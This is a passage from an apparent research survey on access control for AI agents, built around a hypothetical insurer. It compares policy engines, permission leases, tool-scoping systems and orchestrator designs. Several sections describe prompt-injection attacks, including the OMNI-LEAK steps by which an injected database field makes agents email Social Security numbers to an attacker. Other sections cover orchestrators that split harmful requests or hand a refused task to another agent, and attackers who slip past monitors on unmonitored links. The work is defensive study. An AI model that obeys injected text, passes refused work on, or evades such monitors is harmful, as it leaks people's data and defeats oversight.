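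SPKI, a related design, avoids large central access lists. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a hypothetical firewall in front of US Defense Department computers. A list of everyone with access would be huge, and it would need further lists of who could edit which part, since someone in the Army shouldn't decide on access for someone in the Navy. Those lists would reproduce the department's whole structure inside the firewall. In SPKI, the firewall's list has a single entry, for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, and so on down to an enlisted man, who gets permission to use one protocol but can't pass it on.

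Parts of these designs remain in proposals for agents. The policy engine does the job of KeyNote's "compliance checker", which was also separate from the application. Sharma and Shah use delegation records that list the allowed actions, the data they cover and an expiry time, much like an SPKI certificate. But Cedar and AWS Organizations let a denial override a permission, which PolicyMaker and KeyNote did not. Engines have also gone back to looking up information about the requester. For example, the repair-payment rule in the previous section reads the agent's department from a token, so someone has to keep that information correct.

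### Cached rules and delayed revocation

Finance would gain little from having its own engine if every request still had to go to head office, so departments keep copies of the central rules and of the facts those rules need. They may also cache decisions. Govcraft's *Middleware & Auth*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes an optional cache that keeps Cedar decisions for five minutes by default. The cache cuts the time for a check from 10–50 milliseconds to 1–5.

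A cached permission can stay in effect after someone withdraws it. Suppose head office withdraws the claims agent's access to payment records just after finance's engine has refreshed a five-minute copy of that permission. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute can make up to 100 more calls before the copy expires, and each could open a different customer's record. Govcraft's cache would expose fewer records because it stores the answer to one exact request, so the engine has to evaluate a request for another record afresh. Govcraft also clears the cache when the rules reload.

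A lease is a right that lasts for a fixed time unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied how long leases on cached files should last. If a computer reads a file R times a second on average and holds a lease for t seconds, the share of reads that require a check with the server is:

```
1 / (1 + R × t)
```

In their system, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to about 10% of what checking on every read would have produced. Longer leases saved little more, since the server's total traffic with a ten-second lease was only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired.

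The same formula gives the traffic for the insurer if all 300 agents make 20 calls a minute:

| Lease | Calls possible after a withdrawal | Calls per check with head office | Checks per minute, all agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 10 seconds | About 3 | 4.3 | 1,385 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 11 | 545 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 21 | 286 |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 101 | 59 |

Cutting the lease from five minutes to ten seconds reduces the exposure from 100 calls to about three, but head office has to answer 23 times as many checks. That is about 23 checks a second, a light load for a policy engine. The table's figures apply when one lease covers all of an agent's calls. If finance issued a separate lease for each customer's file, an agent that rarely opened the same file twice would need a check for almost every call.

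The delay that short leases cause, and the dependence on head office, may matter more than the traffic. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, on a network where a message and its reply take 100 milliseconds, a ten-second lease would slow responses by 10.1% compared with a lease that never expired, and a 30-second lease by 3.6%. A department with ten-second leases can also work for only ten seconds after it loses contact with head office.

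In Gray and Cheriton's system, the server also had to get approval for any change to a file from every computer that held a lease on it, or wait for the lease to expire. The insurer could adapt this by having head office notify every engine of a withdrawal, and count the withdrawal as complete only when each engine has confirmed it or its lease has expired. Most withdrawals would then take effect almost at once, and the 100 calls would be possible only if the notice failed to arrive.

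An attacker might block an update to the minimum rules. Ellison warns that anyone who can block new lists of revoked certificates can keep a revoked certificate in use, so SPKI doesn't accept the certificate without a current list. Similarly, if the new fraud rule never reaches finance's engine, agents have more access than they should, whereas a missing permit would leave them with less. The engine's copy of the minimum rules therefore needs an expiry date too, after which the engine stops allowing the requests those rules cover.

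According to Ellison, choosing the interval means deciding how long to let others act on a statement one knows to be false. The answer depends on what the agent could do in that time. PolicyMaker's designers suggested requiring fresher proof for high-value transactions, and Sharma and Shah recommend short grants and live checks for high-risk actions. The insurer might use five-minute leases for repair firms' opening hours and ten-second leases for payment records, but check every payment with head office.

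### Which decisions can stay local?

Sharma and Shah conclude that neither central nor federated control is better in general. Central control makes rules and audits simpler, but it adds delay and concentrates risk. Federation keeps authority local but brings outdated information, conflicting rules and slower revocation. They suggest that a department decide low-risk requests using its cached rules and consult a higher authority when a request is ambiguous, could do serious harm or crosses into another domain.

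They also argue that how quickly an update must spread depends on the kind of information. A withdrawn permission should reach every engine quickly, because a delay would be unsafe, and a grant can be a short lease. A tool's description can be out of date for a while without much harm, so requiring every engine to agree on it instantly would slow the system for no benefit.

Tallam, by contrast, wants one decision made with the full context instead of several made with parts of it. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Tallam's engine can run as many copies, and Sharma and Shah send difficult requests upward. They disagree on whether to gather the full context for every action or only for risky ones. The full context adds nothing when an agent looks up a plumber's opening hours, but it is essential when the agent emails an outside firm after reading a payment record, and finance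 holds part of that context.

Neither side has tested its design in a large organization. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that they have not evaluated theirs at large scale, and they list policy conflicts and consistent revocation under federation as open research problems. They base their advice on reasoning and on experience with earlier distributed systems.

### Local knowledge and rule drift

The best argument for local control is that departments know their own data. Finance knows which payment records are provisional and which fields contain bank details. But it doesn't know why the claims agent wants a record. The claims department knows what the task is, but it doesn't know finance's data. This is an argument for having both departments decide on requests between them.

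Local control also makes changes faster, as with the adjuster's rule about the plumber, but only for rules that tighten the central ones or fill gaps in them. A department that wants to relax a minimum rule still has to wait for head office, and it may wait longer than before if head office now has to consider the effect on three engines.

Local rules limit the reach of a department's mistakes about its own agents, but not its mistakes about data that other departments can request. Suppose that 150 of the insurer's agents work in claims, 90 in finance and 60 in personnel. If the claims department mistakenly lets its agents email anyone, the error affects 150 agents instead of 300. But if finance mistakenly opens its payment records to every agent in the company, all 300 can read them. Three teams writing rules may also make more mistakes than one.

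Rule drift is the gradual divergence of rules that should agree. Sharma and Shah describe how one component may express trust as an identity claim, another as a list of approved vendors, and a third as a score. These local conventions become incompatible as systems grow. The departments' engines might all contain the same minimum rule but apply it differently because they label their data differently.

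Under KeyNote's specification, the people who write the rules and the people who write the applications have to agree on the name of each field. KeyNote treats a missing field as empty, and an empty field counts as zero in a numerical test. If a rule permits payments when "amount" is at most 500, but finance's software calls the field "total", a payment of $4,800 would pass because KeyNote would read the amount as zero.

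Consistency therefore depends as much on shared field names and data labels as on shared rules. Sharma and Shah's records also list the version of the policy behind each decision, which would let head office spot an engine still using last month's rules. The insurer could also send all three engines the same test requests every night. If they returned different decisions on a request that only the minimum rules should decide, head office would know that the engines were no longer applying those rules in the same way.

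Sequences of actions that cross departments are harder to control. If the claims agent reads bank details in finance's records and emails them out through the claims mail server, finance's engine has information about the read and the claims engine about the email, but neither has information about both. Finance could attach a condition to the record that bars the agent from contacting outsiders for the rest of the task, but it would have to trust the claims engine to enforce that condition. Sharma and Shah's sample delegation has a similar condition, which lets an agent read and summarize one case but denies it access to outside networks. Alternatively, all engines could report what their agents have read to one shared record, like the one in Kaptein and colleagues' policy function. Decisions would remain local, but every department would depend on a central store of information.

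Scattered logs make such a sequence hard to reconstruct later. If finance's clock runs two seconds fast, its log may place the read after the email. Sharma and Shah treat each timestamp as a range that allows for clock error. When two ranges overlap, an investigator can't tell from the times which event came first, so the logs also need to link each event to the one that caused it. They propose testing whether an investigator can list everything an agent did under a particular delegation without guessing from the times.

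Companies already have some experience with this division of power from federated data governance, in which departments manage their own data sets and decide who may use them, while a central group sets common definitions, sensitivity labels and access standards. An insurer that has done this may already have the shared labels its engines need. But governance committees designed their procedures for people, who might request access to a data set once and then use it for months. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute can combine records from three departments before the committee has read the first request.

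## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be cut, and who should set them?

An agent that can combine records from three departments in a minute can do less harm if it has access to fewer of them. The insurer can narrow the claims agent's permissions at four levels.

| Level | What the limit covers | Claims agent, burst-pipe claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible tools | Which tools appear in the model's list | Customer files, email and repair payments, but not payroll |
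| Calls at this step | Which of those tools it may use now | No payment until it has confirmed that the policy covers the damage |
| Arguments | The details of each call | Payment only to the plumber on this claim, and at most $320 |
| Returned data | How much a tool sends back | The policy and the photographs, but not the bank details |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized.

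Hiding tools from an agent makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the agent also completes fewer tasks. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, tested a simple tool filter on the AgentDojo benchmark. A model picks the tools for a task before work begins, and the agent never sees the others. Attack success fell from 24.3% to 4.6%, but the share of tasks completed when not under attack also fell, from 71.1% to 62.8%. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, argue that the filter is too coarse. Because it ignores arguments passed to a tool, it must either block a tool that the task needs or allow every use of it, including the attacker's.

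An organization can limit both the data an agent receives and the data it sends. If the customer database leaves the account number out of what it returns, the claims agent can't leak it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes personal data from an agent's tool call when the tool doesn't need it, though its 90 test scenarios used simulated model behavior instead of live models.

### Narrowing while the agent works

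The claims agent has to open the file to find out which plumber to pay, so rules written before then can't name the payee. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, tightens its rules as the agent gets more information. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

1. A language model reads the employee's request and writes the first rules. It has seen no outside text yet, so an injected instruction can't affect them.
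2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. It sees the request and the call, but not the result.
3. If a change might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, which is software that tests logical formulas, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't.
5. If they allow nothing new, they take effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve them.

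If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, an update to P′ is automatic only when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Once the agent has opened the file, Progent can narrow "pay any repair firm" to "pay this plumber" without approval. If misleading text in the contractor's estimate causes the model to add a rule allowing outside email, the solver flags the addition and the approver can refuse it.

AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can use at each step, without written conditions on the tools' arguments. Before deployment, it labels tools that change something as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. At each step, the agent proposes its calls. If all of them are low-risk, the agent can use every low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it can use only the tools it proposed. If the proposal is mixed, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step, so the claims agent could not open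 the file and pay the plumber in one step. A second model then compares each high-risk call with a short summary of the task's progress and approves or rejects the call.

Both systems did well on AgentDojo:

| System | Model running the agent | Attack success, before → after | Task success without attacks, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
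| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% → 0.5% | Same or slightly lower |
| Progent | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% → 0.3% | Same or slightly lower |
| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% |
| AgenTRIM | GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 66.0% |
| AgenTRIM | Llama-3.3-70B | 49.2% → 4.3% | 70.1% → 72.2% |

The table doesn't show which system is better, because the two teams started from very different attack rates, although they used the same version of GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's attacks. Neither team tested a model released after 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B resisted most attacks without narrowed permissions, so there were fewer attacks left for narrowing to prevent. The same may be true of newer models.

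On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% with GPT-4o. In all of these Progent tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore come from the rules the model wrote, and the solver's check added no protection. The first set of rules, with no updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

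AgenTRIM raised the average time per task from 4.92 to 8.84 seconds and roughly doubled the cost. Shi and colleagues give no delay or cost figures for Progent, but it adds at least one model call after every tool call.

Neither paper counts false denials, which are legitimate calls that the system blocks. Task success is a poor substitute, because an agent that gets an error message may finish the job another way. AgenTRIM's summaries also stop agents from repeating the same call, and this gain could hide the harm from some wrong refusals.

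Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM used a single injected instruction, which told the agent to visit another website. AgenTRIM treated this as low-risk because the agent only reads the page, and the attack worked about half the time. The insurer would have the same problem if an injected instruction told the claims agent to open another customer's file.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

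MiniScope starts from the agent's plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define for OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act in an account on another service. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a group of operations. MiniScope compares these groups to find which scopes contain which others, then solves:

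```
minimize   Σ cost(v) · x_v
so that    the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan
```

Here x_v is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. Suppose the insurer's customer database has one scope for reading policies, with 3 operations, one for reading photographs, with 2, and one for reading everything about a customer, with 12. For a plan that needs the policy and the photographs, MiniScope requests the two narrow scopes, because together they allow 5 operations and the broad one allows 12. In Google Calendar, though, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total.

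Zhu and colleagues used the method to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested broader permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting email, although the connector only let users read it.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The tests used synthetic requests and did not measure whether attacks succeeded. The design also can't stop an attack that stays inside a granted scope.

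Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope with 3 operations scores as less risky than one with 8 harmless reads, even if one of the 3 changes a customer's bank details. Zhu and colleagues allow for other ways of scoring, but then someone has to decide how much worse it is to change bank details than to read a photograph. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that, in MiniScope, more than one set may have the lowest score.

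### Why the choice of plan matters

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the plan it receives, even if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Suppose a claims agent has to find out whether a customer had a burst pipe last year. It could look in the claims department's own history or read finance's payment record, which contains bank details. If it plans to use the payment record, MiniScope will work out the least access needed to read that record.

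A fixed grant is too wide if it covers both routes and too narrow if it covers only one.

Zhou and Zhang propose looking for a plan that fits the permissions the agent already has. If Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q, A(π) is the permissions that plan π needs, and G is the current grant, the agent should look for:

```
π ∈ Π_q(g)   such that   A(π) ⊆ G
```

The agent should ask for more access, accept a reduced result or seek clarification only if no such plan exists. The claims agent would try the claims history first and ask for finance's record only after finding a gap. Since an agent may have to explore before it can plan, Zhou and Zhang also suggest granting a few permissions for exploration and deciding on the rest separately.

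Agents don't reliably choose the less intrusive route by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, when a less privileged one would have worked. It proposes that agents weigh the permissions each route requires during planning, before they choose one.

Some routes cannot be clearly ranked. Assessing the damage in-house might require access to more of the customer's file. An outside firm would need only the photographs, but they would leave the company. Which is worse depends on what the photographs show and on the insurer's contract with the firm.

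### Tying a call to the task and the record

The Cedar rule described earlier limits the amount of a repair payment but not the payee. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer categories of permission can't fix this, because the right amount and payee often depend on values the agent looks up during the task.

Their system, PAuth, sends the wording of the task to every server involved. Each server uses its own language model to translate the task, once, into the call it should expect. If the employee writes "pay the plumber on this claim the total of the approved invoice", the payment server might expect:

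```
pay(payee  = Claims.plumber_account(claim),
    amount = Claims.invoice_total(claim))
```

The claims server signs each value it returns, together with a record of how it produced the value, so the agent can't alter either. Ordinary software at the payment server then compares the agent's call with the expected one. If the invoice comes to $320, a payment of $321 doesn't match, and neither does $320 to another account. In both cases the system asks the employee.

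Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 bad calls, which changed amounts or recipients, swapped tools or skipped conditions. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every bad call. It is the only one of these systems with a direct result on false denials. Four language models made no errors in the translation on the AgentDojo cases.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the employee reviews each task carefully and words it unambiguously, and that each server's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to lead to extra questions for the user, because PAuth refuses whatever doesn't match. But a task like "handle this claim" names no payee or amount, so PAuth has little to check against. PAuth also trusts each server to report its own data correctly. If the plumber pads the invoice and someone in claims approves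 it, the padded payment goes through.

AC4A, from Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, ties permissions to particular records. Each application arranges its data in a hierarchy and supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. The insurer's might look like this:

```
needed:   read  Customer(8841)::Claim(burst-pipe)::Photographs
granted:  read  Customer(8841)::Claim(burst-pipe)
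```

AC4A subtracts the permissions an agent has been granted from those a call needs, and allows the call if nothing remains. In this example, the grant covers the whole claim, so the agent can see the photographs. AC4A repeats the check for each kind of action, so permission to read never counts toward permission to change. The same permissions can also limit which parts of a web page a browser agent sees, so they restrict the data returned as well as the call.

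An agent can still infer some restricted information from the data it is permitted to read. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent that may read only this week's calendar finds a meeting marked "weekly" and can infer that it will also take place next week. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on booking a flight. They show that the permissions work as designed but report no attack rate. They also assume that each application describes its own operations correctly and that whoever grants permissions grants the right ones.

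### Who can state what a task needs?

All these systems enforce limits that someone or something else has to supply. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a test of credentials limited to one task, the researchers wrote the permitted actions and resources for every task. The insurer can't do that for each request its 300 agents receive, so it has to choose whether a central security team, the departments, the employees who assign the tasks, or a model will set the limits.

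A central team has the expertise to write rules. Zhu and colleagues note that writing correct rules takes considerable skill and that rules written in advance often don't fit what agents end up doing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes handwritten Progent rules as error-prone even with tools that check them. On Agent Security Bench, however, handwritten rules beat the model's, reducing the 3.9% to zero. Most of the model's failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that even people could tell them apart without knowing which to trust. The insurer's head office could supply that knowledge by keeping a list of approved tools for everyone.

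None of these experiments compares rules written by a department with rules written centrally. The closest evidence comes from AgenTRIM, where Betser and colleagues changed the risk labels but not the software. Labeling every tool low-risk sharply raised attack success, while labeling every tool high-risk blocked useful work and lowered task success. Swapping the two labels made both results worse. The researchers add that reading can be high-risk, for example with medical records, and that each organization should set its own labels. At the insurer, the personnel department is more likely than head office to know which of its files contain a doctor's letter.

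Models can write rules for each task, but their accuracy varies. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the plan and the full list of scopes and asked for the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it 70–83% of the time, while Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B found it 20–34% of the time. Some sets were too wide. On average, GPT-5's allowed 3–12% more operations than necessary, and Qwen's allowed up to 119% more. Other sets were too small to complete the plan and would have caused false denials. For plans that span several applications, using GPT-5 also increased the total time from about 5 to 20 seconds and added roughly $0.06 per request. Since a solver can find the smallest set exactly, the insurer has little reason to use a model for this part.

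A model is more useful for working out which actions are relevant to an employee's request. According to Zhou and Zhang, Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) has a model derive rules for each task only from context that the designers have marked as trusted. That context would not include the contractor's estimate. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca has no deterministic check on the model's rules, so a mistake in them would take effect.

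### What approvals can add

The employee who assigned the task knows what it is for, so the agent could ask that employee for permission. But Zhu and colleagues say that asking before every call often leads to decision fatigue, and Sharma and colleagues expect users to turn on automatic approval.

MiniScope prompts the user to approve a whole scope at once, either for one use, for the session or permanently. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. One simulated user, a model told to be careful about security, had to confirm a quarter as often as it did with a separate prompt for each kind of operation. At the same rates, the insurer's agents would still need 540 to 1,800 approvals a day if each received ten requests daily.

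Progent needs fewer decisions of this kind, because only 6% of its rule updates on AgentDojo were expansions. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow unrestricted payments and would always spot a malicious address. Even this ideal reviewer lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point compared with automatic approval, because the rules already stopped nearly every attack.

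These figures measure how often a system would ask for approval, but not how well a tired claims employee would answer the fortieth request of the day, because no real employees took part. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, grouping related calls into one request, and telling the user whether a less intrusive option exists. An employee who sees "read finance's payment record, because the claims history has a gap" can judge the request better than one who sees only the scope's name.

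### Which limits can be the same everywhere

Head office can set outer limits without knowing any particular task. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining a ceiling on each role's permissions, a classifier that narrows permissions to the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The ceilings and the list could be the same across the organization. One rule might be that no agent that has read bank details may email an outsider. Two agents could still get around such a rule if one read the details and the other sent the email. SEAgent addresses this by looking for patterns across agents' interactions.

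An outer limit gives little information about the task itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 cap doesn't mean an agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. The right amount has to come from the employee's request or the claim.

The order in which an engine applies the layers also matters. Progent accepts fixed rules from an organization, its developers and its users, in that order of priority, and the first layer that explicitly allows or forbids a call decides it. A head-office ban therefore holds everywhere, but so does a head-office permit, which the claims department couldn't tighten. An insurer that wants to let departments add restrictions would have to put only bans in the top layer.

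All departments can use the same software to enforce the limits, because none of its functions depend on what the insurer's data means. The software blocks whatever no rule allows, checks whether an update adds permissions, and finds the smallest set of scopes for a plan.

Finance should supply the risk labels, the relative weights of different permissions, and the links between operations and the records they touch for payment records, and the personnel department should supply them for staff files. These change only when a tool or a type of data changes, so head office has time to review them. The payee, the amount and the choice between two routes change with every task, and a central team couldn't review them in time. They have to come from the claim's records and the employee handling the claim.

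## Does an orchestrator agent keep the agents beneath it within bounds?

If the insurer puts an orchestrator agent in charge of burst-pipe claims, the employee's request goes to the orchestrator. The agents that open the files and prepare the payment get only the instructions it writes for them. The orchestrator can add a safeguard by refusing a bad request or leaving out a dangerous step, but in experiments it did so only sometimes. The result depends on the model, the task and the software that connects the agents, and in some tests a group under an orchestrator did more harm than a single agent.

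These experiments vary which agents exchange messages and what each one knows, and mostly measure what models refuse, leak or get wrong. None compares a central policy engine with local ones, so they provide evidence about orchestrators but little about centralized permissions.

### Harmful requests in small pieces

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful user requests, such as writing a phishing email or malware. They tested 13 arrangements, including a single agent, on tasks in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a programming environment. They used six models, but tested only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on all three kinds of task.

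Three of the arrangements split the work among four specialists. Under an orchestrator, the specialists take instructions only from it and report back to it. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. Among peers, any agent can hand work to any other and nobody is in charge. GPT-4o completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator | Chain | Peers |
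| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Code generation | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The orchestrator was the worst arrangement for browser tasks. On the other two kinds of task, it was the best of the three groups but still worse than a single agent. The desktop figures come from only 44 harmful tasks, so the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks.

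A company that tested only ordinary performance would miss the problem. On harmless browser tasks, the group under the orchestrator succeeded 97.6% of the time and the single agent 92.9%. The peers completed the fewest harmless browser tasks (81%) and also the fewest harmful ones.

Hagag and colleagues' explanation is that the specialists see only fragments of the request. Each specialist starts with only the orchestrator's latest instruction in its context. In one test, the user wanted an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain confidential project details. An agent working alone refused. When the orchestrator had one specialist fill in the address, subject and message, and another click "send", no agent refused. In the chain, agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order, so a request for malware may have reached the later agents looking like a normal specification.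 On browser tasks, each peer could see the whole goal and refuse it.

A specialist might not refuse a harmful request because it sees only a fragment of it, but the orchestrator sees the whole request. When GPT-4o worked alone, it refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage. As an orchestrator, it refused 94% when it had one agent to carry out its plan, but only 45% when it had four specialists. It had the same request each time, so its refusals must also depend on the job it was given. With four specialists, its prompt asked it to choose which one to use next. The experiments with shared memory also suggest that fragments aren't the full explanation. Letting every agent see the others' actions and reasoning should have revealed the harmful aim, but the orchestrator's group completed 33% of the harmful browser tasks with shared memory and 31% without it.

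Most of these differences disappeared with better-trained models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement. It completed five of the harmful desktop tasks (11.4%) alone, seven (15.9%) with an orchestrator and one other agent, and three (6.8%) with an orchestrator and four specialists. These counts are too small to rank the arrangements. Qwen3-VL, a weaker model, completed 9% of the harmful browser tasks alone and 40% with an orchestrator and two specialists.

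Hagag and colleagues did not give any of the agents safety instructions or test a policy-checking stage. A policy engine that checks each call separately would probably allow every step of the phishing email, just as the specialists did.

### Two systems with an orchestrator can behave very differently

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested ready-made software for building groups of agents. They built a test framework called SafeAgents and ran GPT-4o agents on four sets of adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of harmful tasks the agents fully completed. "Central" means an orchestrator assigns the work.

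| Test set | Single agent | Magentic-One (central) | LangGraph (central) | LangGraph (decentralized) | Swarm (decentralized) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful code | 62.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% | 24.5% | 73.0% |
| Harmful tasks on websites | 46.0% | 33.6% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Harmful use of other tools | 57.3% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 27.6% | 65.9% |
| Malicious text added to a harmless request | 81.5% | 92.5% | 75.6% | 84.0% | 99.0% |

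Neither type of system is consistently safer. Swarm had the lowest rate on websites and the highest in the last two rows. On harmful code, the two systems with an orchestrator were 31 percentage points apart.

Magentic-One's orchestrator assigns one action at a time, such as "click this button", and takes back control after each. LangGraph's orchestrator hands over a larger part of the task, which gives the receiving agent enough context to recognize a harmful aim. Arora and colleagues, like Hagag and colleagues, argue that small instructions hide harm. The results from Arora and colleagues only partly support this, since Magentic-One completed fewer of the harmful website tasks than a single agent that had the whole request.

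Some failures came from what the software did after a refusal. If Magentic-One's planner refused to write a plan, the system had no instruction to stop, so it called the other agents anyway. They usually refused as well. In the tests of harmful tool use, the agents beneath the orchestrator stopped 52% of runs and the planner stopped 3.5%. Occasionally, when one agent refused a task, an orchestrator gave it to another. At the insurer, the claims agent could refuse to pay a suspicious invoice and the orchestrator could then ask a finance agent to pay it. Ordinary software could prevent this by suspending a task after any refusal until a person reviews it.

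The two studies also disagree. An orchestrator was the riskiest choice for Hagag and colleagues' browser tasks, but LangGraph's centralized version did about as well on websites as the decentralized systems. Both teams used GPT-4o, but their tasks, prompts, division of tools and instruction size all differed. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of multi-agent systems, warns that changing the architecture can alter message routes, shared information, agents' authority and oversight all at once. It recommends that researchers state which of these they varied. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the orchestrator itself caused a result.

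### Which messages can do the most damage?

A group of agents can also go wrong when one of them passes on false information. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a setting close to the insurer's, where five agents handle refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. One deals with the customer, one reads the customer's records, one is responsible for policy, one carries out transactions and one supervises. The researchers replaced the messages on one link between two agents with plausible false information, then counted how often a correct decision became wrong.

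When the agents were arranged in a chain, about 35% of these attacks succeeded. When every agent could message every other, about 10% succeeded, because agents received true messages alongside the false one. In a debate task where all agents had received the same question, attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time on average, because each agent could check the answer itself.

This helps explain why the rankings differ between studies. Extra links protect against a false fact because some agents may know the true one. They don't protect in the same way against a harmful request from the user, because the request is the same for every agent that receives it. Safety then depends on whether any agent recognizes the harm and can stop the work.

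Within a given arrangement, a few links did most of the damage. The most dangerous 20% accounted for 59% of the successful attacks on customer service. Li and colleagues developed a score, also called MESA, to find such links without attacking the system:

```
MESA(e) = (1/8) · Σ r_f(e)
```

Here e is a link, and r_f(e) rates, from 0 to 1, how risky the link looks on feature f. Six of the eight features describe the network, for example whether a message has another route to its destination. The other two measure how much accuracy on harmless tasks falls when the link is removed or its messages are blanked out.

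Li and colleagues then added a detector that compared each message with the receiver's other evidence:

| Links monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring the top fifth of the links was nearly as effective as monitoring all of them and blocked fewer legitimate messages. But even full monitoring let about two-thirds of the attacks through. An attacker who knew which links the detector covered could use the unmonitored links, and succeeded up to 97% of the time in some arrangements.

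The agents trusted reports from the customer database more than messages from the customer. That is a problem for the insurer, because its customer files include documents that outsiders wrote. If an agent summarizes the contractor's estimate for the orchestrator, a false figure from the contractor may look like the insurer's own data.

Li and colleagues used open-weight models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might question false messages more often. Their detector also checks whether a message is true, not whether an agent has permission to act on it.

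### How data leaked through a correct permission check

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that had access control. An orchestrator directed a database agent and an email agent. The database had one table that every user could read and another, with employees' Social Security numbers, that only privileged users could read. The database agent had the permissions of whoever was using the system at the time, so in an unprivileged attacker's session it couldn't read the numbers, however the attacker worded the request.

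The attack therefore used someone else's session:

1. The attacker put an instruction into a text field in the open table.
2. A privileged employee asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in.
3. To answer it, the database agent read the field and mistook the text for an instruction. It retrieved the Social Security numbers, which this employee was allowed to see.
4. It returned the numbers to the orchestrator and told it to send them on.
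5. The orchestrator passed the job to the email agent, which sent the numbers to the attacker.

The database check correctly kept the attacker out and let the privileged employee in. But it tested only who was using the system, not whether a question about someone's department required Social Security numbers. The three agents together acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's authority to carry out the attacker's instruction.

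A grant limited to the task would have covered only the open table, so the database agent could not have read the numbers. Rules over sequences of actions could also have blocked the email, if the engine's record covered both agents. Naik and colleagues did not test either defense or any formal limit on the authority one agent can pass to another.

They ran ten attacks in two versions each, with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times. That made 3,000 runs for each of five models:

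| Model | Average number of questions per leak |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 3,000 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

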